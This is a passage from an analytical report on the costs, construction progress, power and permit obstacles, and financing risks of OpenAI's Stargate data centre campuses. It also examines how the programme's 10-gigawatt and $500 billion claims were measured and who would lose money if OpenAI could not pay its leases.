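The Ohio price is the $33 billion planned for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation in Pike County. The plant in the second row has to be larger than a gigawatt because it also powers the cooling. Crusoe's small turbines may cost more or less than a conventional plant, so these shares are rough, but power probably accounts for at least half of the gap.

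Hyperion is a useful check on the effect of on-site power because the utility builds its power plants. The $27 billion for its buildings and site equipment works out to $16.5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, only 9% less than Abilene. If both figures are right, Cleanview's "typical" shell may be cheaper than the buildings that large clusters of Nvidia chips need, and on-site power may explain less of the difference than Cleanview suggests.

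The cost figures for the other two campuses are not very reliable. Amazon's $11 billion works out to $5 billion per gigawatt if it covers the full 2.2 gigawatts planned in Indiana, but $28 billion per gigawatt if it covers only the seven buildings open in October 2025. In a draft of its filing, SpaceX put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 billion per gigawatt. It later deleted the figure and claimed only that its costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". The draft figure may exclude the existing building and turbines that belong to others.

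Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* concludes from the disclosure that Anthropic's payments could cover SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. That spending figure can't include the chips, because at $2.7 million per megawatt the two clusters would have cost about $1.2 billion, while Valor's fund spent $5.4 billion on a single batch of equipment.

Having more partners mostly raises financing costs, which increase the rent but hardly affect the cost of construction. If Abilene's owners paid 2.75 percentage points more interest on their $9.4 billion of loans than a company like Amazon would, the difference would add about $260 million a year, or 1.7% of the buildings' cost. That estimate is probably too high, because 2.75 points is the full gap between the guaranteed and unguaranteed debt for Anthropic's chips. OpenAI's payments also have to cover profits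 for Crusoe, Blue Owl's investors and Oracle. Anthropic has only Amazon's profit to cover in Indiana, but Amazon hasn't published what it charges, so outsiders can't tell which lab pays less for computing.

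## How much of the $500 billion and 10 gigawatts exists

In November 2026, Abilene was still the only American Stargate site known to be running. Its share of the 10 gigawatts depends on whether the count includes the last two buildings, which Oracle has not confirmed. It also depends on whether the 10 gigawatts refer to IT power or facility power, which OpenAI has left unclear. The table uses Epoch AI's cost estimates.

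| Abilene | Six buildings, confirmed | Eight buildings, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $23.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| Share of $500 billion | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Share of the first $100 billion | 23% | 31% |
| IT power | 618 MW | 824 MW |
| IT power as a share of 10 gigawatts | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| Facility power | 882 MW | 1,176 MW |
| Facility power as a share of 10 gigawatts | 8.8% | 11.8% |

The owners and the press give higher figures for Abilene, up to $55 billion. That would be 11% of the $500 billion and 55% of the first $100 billion.

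By November 2026, 22 of the 48 months (46%) had passed. The shares may overstate how far behind the programme is, because they leave out money already spent on unfinished campuses. But the partners had promised to start spending the first $100 billion "immediately", and nearly two years later the one working campus accounts for about a third of that sum, according to Epoch AI's figures.

### The sites one by one

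In April 2026 Epoch AI listed seven American sites. Six of them have a combined planned facility power of 9.3 gigawatts, and the seventh, in Lordstown, Ohio, could add as much as 0.3 gigawatts. OpenAI has since leased an eighth site, in Pike County, Ohio, that is larger than the other seven together.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned facility power (IT power) | Operating IT power | Due | Latest evidence |
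|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW (824 MW) | 618 MW confirmed, 824 MW estimated | End of 2026 | Oracle's statement, September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW (1,400 MW) | 0 | November 2028 | Steel frames for three buildings, April 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex | Oracle | 2.2 GW (1,750 MW) | 0 | End of 2028 | Buildings near completion but without power, October 2026 |
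| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank, according to Epoch AI | 1.2 GW (857 MW) | 0 | End of 2028 | Steel and roofing on the first building, March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | 0 | End of 2028 | Foundations, February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | 0 | End of 2028 | Groundbreaking, June 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | 0 | Unknown | Some cleared land, February 2026 |
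| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not announced | About 10 GW (8,000 MW) | 0 | 2028 to 2032 | Signed lease, August 2026 |

The evidence for Port Washington and Lordstown is the oldest, so either site may have advanced since. Several of the due dates are also rough. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) bases its estimate for Milam County on earlier campuses, which took about two to two and a half years from land clearing to a gigawatt. That pace would give January 2028, but Epoch AI added a year because delays are more common than early finishes. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) likewise adds a year to a date in a stormwater permit.

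Developers had promised the first buildings at two of these sites for late 2026. Oracle (2025) scheduled the first Shackelford County building for the second half of that year. But according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), a Texas state filing lists a construction completion date of 15 February 2027. Vantage could hand over a shell before then, but the filing makes a finished building in 2026 unlikely. Epoch AI allows six more months to install and test equipment, so it expects the building to start operating in August 2027. It has also lowered its projection for the whole campus from 4.2 million to 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

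According to Data Center Map, SB Energy planned to complete the first building at the Milam County site by 15 October 2026, at a cost of $470 million. There is no confirmation that it did, and at the start of September the company was not yet operating any data centres.

The owner of the chips in Milam County is also less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI names SoftBank based on announcements from 2025. But Baxtel, a data centre directory, lists two buildings there under 15-year triple-net leases that an OpenAI affiliate signed in January 2026. Tenants with such leases usually supply their own equipment, so OpenAI may have to buy the chips or find another company to own them.

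The published estimate of the Michigan campus's cost has risen from about $10 billion, reported by the Financial Times in late 2025, to $16 billion in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026). The new figure is $11.4 billion per gigawatt of facility power, close to the $12.5 billion at Abilene, so it probably covers the buildings and site equipment but not the chips.

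### The count by stage

Sorting the sites by the five stages gives a better picture than the operating share alone:

| Stage | Seven sites of April 2026 | With Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 9.3 to 9.6 GW | About 19.5 GW |
| Contracted | 6.9 to 9.3 GW | 17 to 19 GW |
| Financed, buildings only | About 6.7 GW | About 6.7 GW |
| Built | Up to 1.2 GW | Up to 1.2 GW |
| Operating | 0.9 to 1.2 GW | 0.9 to 1.2 GW |

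The range for contracted capacity is wide because OpenAI has ordered less than the campuses could hold. Its known commitments total 6.9 gigawatts, with 1.2 at Abilene, 4.5 from Oracle and 1.2 in Milam County. The total is 9.3 gigawatts if the leases cover the full capacity of every campus except Lordstown. Part of the gap may also come from measuring the Oracle contract in IT power and the campuses in facility power.

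The financed row counts the four campuses with known or reported bank loans for their buildings: Abilene, Shackelford County, Port Washington and Doña Ana County. It leaves out Michigan and Milam County, which clearly have some funding too, since construction has started there. Oracle says it has secured the funding for its part of the OpenAI contract.

The largest drop is between capacity financed and capacity built. Developers have lenders for more than five times the capacity they have finished. This is fairly normal for a programme in its second year, because loans close near the start of construction, which takes two or three years. It also means most of the risk of delay is still ahead.

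By Epoch AI's estimates, the seven sites would cost at most about $273 billion, chips included, or 55% of the $500 billion, even though they hold nearly all of the 10 gigawatts. Abilene, Shackelford County, Doña Ana County and Milam County account for $183 billion of that. Port Washington and Saline Township would add $81 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, and Lordstown would add up to $9 billion. On these figures, the plan passes $500 billion only if it includes Pike County, which would cost about $304 billion.

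OpenAI may expect higher prices than Epoch AI does. Another likely explanation is that the $500 billion no longer measures what it did in January 2025.

### From money invested to capacity "secured"

By the summer of 2025 OpenAI was already calling two projects in Texas part of Stargate although SoftBank had no part in them, as Quartz noted. The figures announced since January 2025 have counted different things:

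| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Money that one company intends to invest |
| September 2025 | Nearly 7 GW and over $400 billion | Planned sites, plus projects with CoreWeave |
| 23 April 2026 | More than 8 GW | Capacity that OpenAI has "identified" |
| 29 April 2026 | More than 10 GW | Contracts that OpenAI has signed |

The partners' September 2025 announcement, which SoftBank also published, referred to a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January". The January statement included no figure in gigawatts. Adding one let OpenAI measure its progress by how much power it had under contract, regardless of who paid for the buildings.

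The partners' September figures for each group of sites are hard to reconcile with their stated total of "nearly 7" gigawatts. They wrote that three new Oracle sites and a possible expansion at Abilene could deliver over 5.5 gigawatts, and that the two SoftBank sites could reach 1.5. Those add up to more than 7 gigawatts before counting Abilene's existing campus and the CoreWeave projects. The site figures were probably maximums. OpenAI and Oracle later dropped the Abilene expansion.

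The partners probably counted OpenAI's future payments for computing as part of the $400 billion investment. The announcement valued the Oracle agreement at more than $300 billion over five years, which is what OpenAI is to pay Oracle. Construction would cost roughly half as much, $135 billion to $171 billion. Replacing the $300 billion with the construction cost lowers the total to between $235 billion and $271 billion, close to the $210 billion to $266 billion that seven gigawatts would cost at Epoch AI's prices.

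A third claim in the announcement has already failed or nearly failed. The Lordstown and Milam County sites were to "scale to 1.5 gigawatts over the next 18 months", that is, by March 2027, and Lordstown was to start operating in 2026. But in April 2026 Epoch AI saw no large-scale data centre construction in Lordstown, and it does not expect Milam County to be finished before the end of 2028.

### Testing the 10-gigawatt claim

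OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, after adding more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) specifies that this capacity is in signed contracts. Amazon accounted for 2 of the added gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*.

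The claim is plausible if it counts contracts. Known orders at Stargate sites total 6.9 gigawatts, and Amazon's 2 gigawatts bring the total to 8.9. OpenAI also buys computing from CoreWeave, Google and others, who would have to supply only 1.1 gigawatts to reach 10. The timing also fits. Digitimes reports that OpenAI had secured about 7.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and 3 more would bring it to 10.5.

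A figure published six days before the claim fits it less well. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) described an OpenAI graphic with only "more than 8GW" identified. OpenAI may have left out Amazon's 2 gigawatts, which would explain most of the difference.

OpenAI secured the 10 gigawatts years before its 2029 deadline, but about four months later than it had planned. In September 2025 it expected to secure the full amount by the end of that year, and it missed that target, according to a report by The Information cited by The Decoder. The April post mentions only the 2029 deadline.

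In *Stargate Powers Some Gaslights*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler accuses OpenAI of reaching the goal by "completely changing the field on which they play". OpenAI partly answers this criticism in its post, writing that financing and partnerships may change, but "what matters is capacity coming online at scale, on time".

This position is reasonable for OpenAI as a user of computing, because a model trains equally well on chips that Amazon, Oracle or a joint venture paid for, provided enough of them are in one place. It is much weaker as an account of the promise made at the White House. Amazon might have built its 2 gigawatts anyway and rented them to someone else, so OpenAI can secure more capacity without causing anyone to invest more. And if the measure is capacity coming online, the figure for the Stargate sites is about 1 gigawatt.

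The website AI Directory repeats OpenAI's claim that it is more than halfway to the 10-gigawatt target. Contracts had passed the halfway mark of 5 gigawatts by the summer of 2025, counting Abilene and the Oracle deal, but operating data centres were still far below it in November 2026.

OpenAI has far more computing capacity than Abilene supplies. Converge Digest puts OpenAI's total at an estimated 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.2 in 2023. At the end of 2025, Abilene had two buildings running, with 206 megawatts of IT power or 294 megawatts of facility power. That is 11% of the total if OpenAI measured IT power, or 15% if it measured facility power. The rest came from other suppliers.

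Besides giving up the Abilene expansion, OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder. Its goal for 2030 is now 30 gigawatts, three times the original target.

### What could be operating by the end of 2027

FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have*, a forecast from about May 2026, projects 2.2 gigawatts at the end of 2027. It needs some caution because the text seems to be machine-written and gives the wrong date for the five sites announced in September 2025. The figure is also presented as OpenAI's total capacity, but that would be barely more than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI reported for 2025. It makes sense only as a forecast for the Stargate sites, which the text mostly discusses.

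Epoch AI's July estimates lead to a similar number. Epoch expects three buildings in Shackelford County to be operating by 18 November 2027, with 420 megawatts of IT power, or about 600 megawatts of facility power. Together with all of Abilene, that makes 1.24 gigawatts of IT power (12% of the 10 gigawatts) or 1.8 gigawatts of facility power (18%). The estimated cost would be $47 billion, 9% of the $500 billion. Milam County could add some capacity if its first building opens well before the rest. Abu Dhabi, which FutureSearch includes, could also add some.

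The developers would then need to add 7.5 gigawatts of facility power in 2028 to go from 1.8 gigawatts to the 9.3 planned at the six main sites. In 2026 they are adding about 0.9 gigawatts, all at Abilene. The increase is conceivable because five campuses can grow at once and seven of Shackelford County's ten buildings are scheduled for 2028. But even short delays would push several gigawatts into 2029.

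### Buildings without power

The New Mexico campus is financed but unfinished. More than 4,000 people were working on the site in October 2026, and the data centre buildings were close to completion, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). In June, Epoch AI had seen no completed roofs, so "close to completion" may refer to the outer structures. The buildings had no electricity, and the developers hadn't started building the power plant.

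Oracle plans to power the campus with about 7,000 fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. Cleanview notes that such cells generally served sites of a few megawatts before the AI boom, while this plant would have 2.45 gigawatts. It needs two things that the developers don't yet have:

- The plant needs a state air quality permit. Officials postponed the public hearing from September to 7 December, and the hearing officer acknowledged that it could slip again. In October the state environment department disclosed that updated modelling had doubled the expected concentrations of pollutants.
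- The plant also needs a gas pipeline. The state twice refused its route, and the expected date has moved to February 2027, as Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, reports. New Mexico's attorney general has since told federal regulators that their review was inadequate, while a dozen other states want them to approve the pipeline faster.

Oracle is trying to arrange backup power from the local utility, El Paso Electric. The campus can't run until it has one source or the other, even if its buildings are finished. The $165 billion in Stan's title is 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of $66.3 billion for the site, so it probably covers more than construction and a first set of chips. If published totals are added up, this one unpowered campus accounts for a third of the $500 billion.

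The Shackelford County campus faces a similar risk. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 gigawatts of generating capacity there and no public plans to connect to the grid. That is almost 30% more capacity than the campus should need, so it can keep running while some engines are out of service, but the extra capacity doesn't help if the gas supply or a permit is late.

Port Washington and Saline Township will draw on the grid, so they don't need their own power plants. They still need substations, and FutureSearch reports waits of up to five years for transformers in some markets.

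### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 American voters elected several governors who had campaigned against the rapid growth of data centres. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause on new data centres. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, including 88.4 in Texas.

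Voters also passed, or were about to pass, 46 local measures, according to a Bloomberg Economics count cited in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). At least 17 were outright bans on large data centres. Nearly half of those bans seem to have been in Ohio, where Lordstown had already banned future data centres by April.

Cleanview stresses that the governors promised pauses and new rules, and that few if any can act alone. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections, but Republicans still control the state senate 19 to 12. Her Republican predecessor, Greg Abbott, had begun pausing state permits and grid approvals in August. In Ohio, Amy Acton supports a moratorium until data centres meet conditions such as using union labour, paying their full utility costs and supplying their own energy, but Republicans kept both chambers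 of the legislature.

The effect on Stargate depends on how far along each site is. In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse cite a rule of thumb for Texas from Gordon Johnson, an analyst at GLJ Research. Under this rule, projects with power, permits and steel continue, those with power but no state environmental permit are delayed by 12 to 18 months, and those with neither move to other states or are cancelled.

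Stargate's three Texas sites account for 4.4 of the 9.3 gigawatts at the six main sites, and all three have steel frames standing. Abilene also has its power. The other two should continue if they already have every permit they need, but Hinojosa has called for a halt to "any approvals for any data centers", which could delay later buildings or generators. A delay of 12 to 18 months would push Shackelford County's first three buildings from 2027 to late 2028 or 2029 and leave Abilene as the only large American Stargate campus at the end of 2027.

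Pike County is more exposed because it has a lease but no data centre under construction, and the gas plant it needs has no financing. The plan includes its own power, which is one of Acton's conditions, so she could let it proceed on terms that raise its cost. OpenAI is planning another large campus in Georgia, Project Camellia, but Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms wants a pause on all new construction.

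Two days after the election, OpenAI published commitments to the communities near its data centres. It promised to avoid non-disclosure agreements, use less power at peak times and ensure that residents don't pay for its electricity. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said some projects might be late, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. The morning after the vote, senior leaders at OpenAI had privately discussed whether to reset expectations for the company's 2027 capacity, according to *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

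Any cut to the 2027 figure would come mainly from Shackelford County or from suppliers outside the Stargate sites, because little else is due that year. The votes threaten far more of the capacity planned for 2028 and later. Texas has nearly 30% of all American data centre capacity due in 2028, and the research firm SemiAnalysis warned before the election that a delay of even a few months there could change the national total.

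## Who loses if OpenAI cannot pay

OpenAI's campuses have different owners, lenders and guarantors, but they all depend on payments from OpenAI. The company does not yet earn enough to make those payments, so it has to grow very fast and keep raising money until it does.

### What OpenAI expects to spend and earn

OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing from 2026 to 2030, according to a company presentation seen by the Financial Times and summarised in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). In February it had given investors a target of around $600 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026). The $856 billion is a forecast, but OpenAI has already committed to much of it. It has agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft, though some of those payments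 probably fall after 2030.

With OpenAI's other costs, which come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, the forecast adds up:

| 2026 to 2030 | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $840 billion | $168 billion |
| Computing | $856 billion | $171 billion |
| Other spending | $262 billion | $52 billion |
| Shortfall ("cash burn") | $278 billion | $56 billion |

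OpenAI projects revenue of $36 billion in 2026, $350 billion in 2030, and a combined $454 billion in the three years between. Those three years average about $151 billion each, so its forecast for 2028 is probably near $150 billion.

These forecasts are OpenAI's own. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so the figures for its actual results come from unnamed people. One of them told Bloomberg that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The adjusted operating loss, which excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

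EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that growth then stalled, with revenue running at the same yearly rate as two months earlier, and that the quarter was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections. The miss looks smaller next to the July presentation, which projected about $36 billion for 2026. Revenue for the year will be at most about that much if the fourth quarter brings in $12.5 billion and the first was no better than the second. OpenAI may have raised its target after a strong summer and then missed the higher one.

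Investors have covered the losses so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and by 6 November it had received another $11 billion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The year's fundraising would cover about half of the projected cash burn, so OpenAI would still need $136 billion to $145 billion by the end of 2030.

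### The revenue OpenAI needs in 2028

Suppose OpenAI's spending in 2028 equals the five-year average, with $171 billion for computing and $52 billion for everything else, and that investors and lenders supply the average $56 billion. OpenAI would then need revenue of $168 billion, more than three times its present rate. Without any new money it would need $224 billion. If it pays its other costs first, it can pay these shares of its computing bill:

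| Revenue in 2028 | With $56 billion of new money | Without new money |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 31% | Nothing |
| $82 billion | 50% | 18% |
| $138 billion | 82% | 50% |
| $168 billion | 100% | 68% |
| $224 billion | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI could therefore grow by 28% a year, reach $82 billion in 2028, raise $56 billion that year and still pay only half its bill. The calculation is rough, because the bill will probably start below the average and end above it, and OpenAI could cut other costs or postpone non-binding orders.

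OpenAI could also sell more shares, so its shareholders would normally lose before its landlords do. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, selling enough shares to cover half the average computing bill would dilute existing shareholders by about 6%. At $200 billion, it would dilute them by 30%. OpenAI would probably stop paying only if investors had largely given up on it, or if it thought it could force its suppliers to accept less.

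OpenAI's financial cushion comes partly from companies involved in supplying its computing. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. Amazon sells computing to OpenAI, Nvidia makes the chips OpenAI uses, and SoftBank owns most of OpenAI's landlord in Ohio.

### Half the rent at Oracle's campuses

Now suppose that from 2028 OpenAI pays half of what it owes at every site and gives back half the capacity.

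At Abilene and the four campuses under the 4.5-gigawatt contract, Oracle loses first, because it owes its landlords the full rent whatever OpenAI does. The table shows a year with all 4.5 gigawatts running, based on the reported contract price, Oracle's disclosed lease commitments and Epoch AI's construction costs. It spreads the cost of computing equipment over five years.

| $ billion a year | OpenAI pays in full | OpenAI pays half |
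|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments | 60 | 30 |
| Oracle's rent | 14 to 17 | 14 to 17 |
| Chips and other computing equipment | 18 to 23 | 18 to 23 |
| Left for electricity, staff, interest and profit | 20 to 28 | −10 to −2 |

This rent figure is somewhat too high because it includes some leases for other customers. Even so, Oracle would go from a comfortable surplus to a loss, before counting electricity or interest. To cover the rent and equipment alone, it would have to rent out the idle half for 7% to 33% of what OpenAI had agreed to pay, which would not be hard to get in a normal market.

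At Abilene, the landlords should be safe as long as Oracle is solvent. If OpenAI pays the same price per gigawatt there, half its payments would come to about $8 billion a year. Oracle's rent would be about $2.4 billion a year if it is 16% of the buildings' cost, as in the hypothetical $10 billion campus. Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital would lose money only if Oracle also stopped paying, and the banks would lose money only after the owners' 37% equity was gone.

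Investors already treat a shortfall at OpenAI as a problem for Oracle. On 4 December 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue target, the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose to a record 3.85% of the amount insured, according to Infobae's *El tropiezo de ingresos de OpenAI dispara a niveles récord el riesgo* (2026). Oracle's shares fell 7.8%. If creditors recover 40% of their money after a default, the usual assumption, that price implies an annual default risk of about 6.4% (3.85% ÷ 0.6) and a 27% chance of default within five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

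Some lenders to the landlords could already lose money, although OpenAI hasn't missed a payment. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critical newsletter article, cites reports that the $18 billion loan for the New Mexico campus has traded at around 90 cents on the dollar. A bank that sold its share at that price would lose about 10%.

Oracle's weaker credit also costs it cash before anyone defaults. According to Freedom Bunker's *Delayed Revenue, Delayed Cash Flow* (2026), a partisan summary of a Morgan Stanley credit note, S&P's downgrade required Oracle to post more collateral with the utility that is due to power Port Washington. Much of the power there may not arrive until mid-2028, according to the note. OpenAI presumably pays nothing for a campus that can't run, so Oracle could lose income from the delay even while OpenAI is solvent.

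### Half the rent in Ohio

In Pike County, SB Energy's shareholders lose first. Little rent would be at risk in 2028, because OpenAI expects only 800 megawatts that year. If SB Energy's $430 billion data centre backlog is spread over 20 years and its three campuses charge the same per megawatt, OpenAI would owe about $1.9 billion a year for those 800 megawatts. Losing half of that would still cost SB Energy more than three times its present annual revenue.

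Nvidia's guarantee would not pay out quickly. SB Energy would first have to notify Vela I Holdings, the OpenAI affiliate that rents the first building, and give it time to pay, according to Perera. Nvidia would then have its own period to pay the rent and keep the lease in force, though it would not have to. SB Energy blacked out the length of both periods in its filing. A second OpenAI company guarantees the lease, but it would probably be short of money too.

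SB Energy may also hesitate to press its claim. It warns that its board could have conflicts of interest in enforcing its rights, because all its data centre tenants are related parties.

Nvidia's cheapest choice may be to top up the rent. On the same assumptions, paying half the rent for all 4.25 guaranteed gigawatts would cost about $5 billion a year, while selling all nine buildings at a loss cost Nvidia $27 billion or $63 billion in the earlier example. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as saying that the company's exposure falls as OpenAI makes its lease payments. A default in the first years of a lease would therefore cost Nvidia the most.

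Lenders to unfinished buildings, and to the half of the campus that has no guarantor yet, would be the next to lose money after SB Energy's shareholders. OpenAI or whoever finances its chips would bear the chips' loss in value, because SB Energy's lease covers only the buildings.

### Half the rent in Abu Dhabi

G42 would probably take the first loss at Stargate UAE, because it owns the buildings and probably the chips. But OpenAI's contract there is unpublished, and if Oracle has promised to pay G42 for capacity that OpenAI uses, Oracle would take the first loss instead.

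G42 has no known project loan for the campus, so it is unclear who would lose next. Abu Dhabi could afford to support the company and has strategic reasons to, since it wants AI computing in the country. G42 could offer the campus to the other American technology companies it has talked to, but export licences and Iran's threats would narrow the choice of tenants.

### What another tenant would pay

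Oracle's resale of older capacity and Microsoft's move into the Abilene expansion are encouraging, but both happened while computing was scarce, and OpenAI is more likely to stop paying when computing is plentiful.

The big cloud companies might then be poor replacement tenants. They own many data centres, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) points out that they could move work out of leased buildings and into their own if demand fell. Other landlords might also be looking for tenants. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more and sublets them for shorter periods, partly to OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, its bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that it would default, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. If it failed, its 51 data centres could compete with Oracle's for customers.

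The chips are worth less each year. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running models on discarded hardware, tracks second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips:

| Chip | Launch price | Price in March 2026 | Age | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 | $1,900 | 5.8 years | 27% |
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 | $60 | 7.8 years | 48% |

The A100's average annual loss is very close to the 28% that Cottier and colleagues assume, but the paper finds that chips lose value slowly at first and faster later. It fits the formula P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age, τ sets how long the decline takes and β sets its shape, and it finds β greater than 1. If β were 2, a chip that fell to the A100's final price over the same period would keep about 80% of its launch price after two years, compared with 53% at a constant rate.

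An early default would therefore do less damage to the value of Oracle's chips than a late one. In January 2028 Abilene's chips will be roughly one to two years old, and those at the newer campuses will be almost new. Their resale value would still fall if many owners sold at once. Prices for single second-hand cards may also be a poor guide to the price of 72-chip cabinets.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) treats short-lived chips as less of a problem. It argues that new data centres typically earn back their cost within a few quarters, and that owners can move older chips to lighter work. The second point is reasonable, but the first doesn't fit Oracle's contract, under which construction would cost $135 billion to $171 billion and OpenAI would pay about $60 billion a year. Even with no other costs, Oracle would need more than two years of full payments to recover the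 construction cost, or at least four and a half years if OpenAI paid only half.

### The deals side by side

The table puts the results together. "None known" means no party is known to have disclosed such a term, so one may still exist.

| Site | Loses first | Loses next | Chip owner | Guarantee of OpenAI's payments | What others could rent | Missing terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | Oracle | Building owners, then banks | Oracle | None known | Finished buildings with chips | OpenAI's minimum payments and right to cancel |
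| Oracle's other sites | Oracle | Developers and their investors, then banks | Oracle | None known | Newer chips, but some buildings may lack power | The same |
| Ohio, first 4.25 GW | SB Energy's shareholders | Nvidia if the building is finished, lenders if not | Not announced | Nvidia, up to $105 billion | Buildings, mainly for Nvidia equipment | Time allowed to pay late rent |
| Ohio, other 3.75 GW | SB Energy's shareholders | Lenders | Not announced | None yet | Nothing until SB Energy builds it | The guarantor |
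| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | Unclear | Probably G42 | None known | Buildings and chips, with export licences | OpenAI's whole contract |

OpenAI is the main user in every row, and it has put in little or no equity beyond its $500 million in SB Energy. The known lease terms are 15 years or more, at least three times the five years over which the Oracle table spreads the cost of chips.

The sites differ most in which company stands between OpenAI and the lenders. Oracle does at Abilene, and Nvidia does for half of the Ohio project, though its obligation is much narrower. Van Nieuwerburgh describes labs without credit ratings as effectively renting the balance sheets of stronger companies. This protects lenders only while those companies remain financially sound.

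Lenders demand less equity when a data center's user has good credit. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that debt covers about 90% of the cost of Meta's Hyperion campus, whose bonds S&P rated A+. At Abilene, debt covers 63% of the cost.

### Spread out or stacked up

The State of AI reports that Jensen Huang dismissed the charge of circular financing in Ohio with "No. OpenAI will pay the lease". That reply does not address who loses if OpenAI cannot pay.

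Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, gives a better argument that the financial system could cope. In his stress test, described in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of their value, but lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion of AI infrastructure debt he counts. The first losses fall mostly on private credit funds, and through them on pension plans and endowments. Many of these funds don't rely heavily on short-term borrowing, so they would absorb losses gradually rather than face a run as banks did in 2008.

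Critics think the same few companies carry too much of the risk. Dubitsky argues that Oracle's credit rating should be six steps lower. The AI Now Institute's *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* warns that circular deals among a handful of buyers could set off a chain of losses in a downturn. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, made a similar case. By the summer of 2026 he was less worried that many loans would fall due at once, because developers had begun to sell bonds, but he still saw too much concentration (PREA Quarterly, 2026).

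Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov, officials at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also doubt that the risk stays outside the banks (Bloomberg Government, *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026). In their BIS note, they point out that banks provide credit lines to the companies that hold the debt, so trouble in refinancing or a call on a guarantee could bring losses back to the banks. Hepp accepts that banks are important lenders but expects others to take losses first.

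One side is mostly describing who legally holds the debt and the other whose payments support it, so they disagree less than they seem to. The reported loans for Abilene, Shackelford County, Port Washington and Doña Ana County total about $65 billion. They belong to separate projects with different owners, but all depend on OpenAI paying Oracle. If Hepp's estimate of $250 billion in project and data centre loans includes them, these four OpenAI campuses account for about a quarter of it.

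A model by Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su helps separate the effect of these links from that of weak demand. They simulated a future in which AI proves less productive than hoped, and found that removing the spillovers between key firms reduced losses by roughly 30%, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. Weak demand still caused most of the losses, so banning circular deals would not have made the buildout safe.

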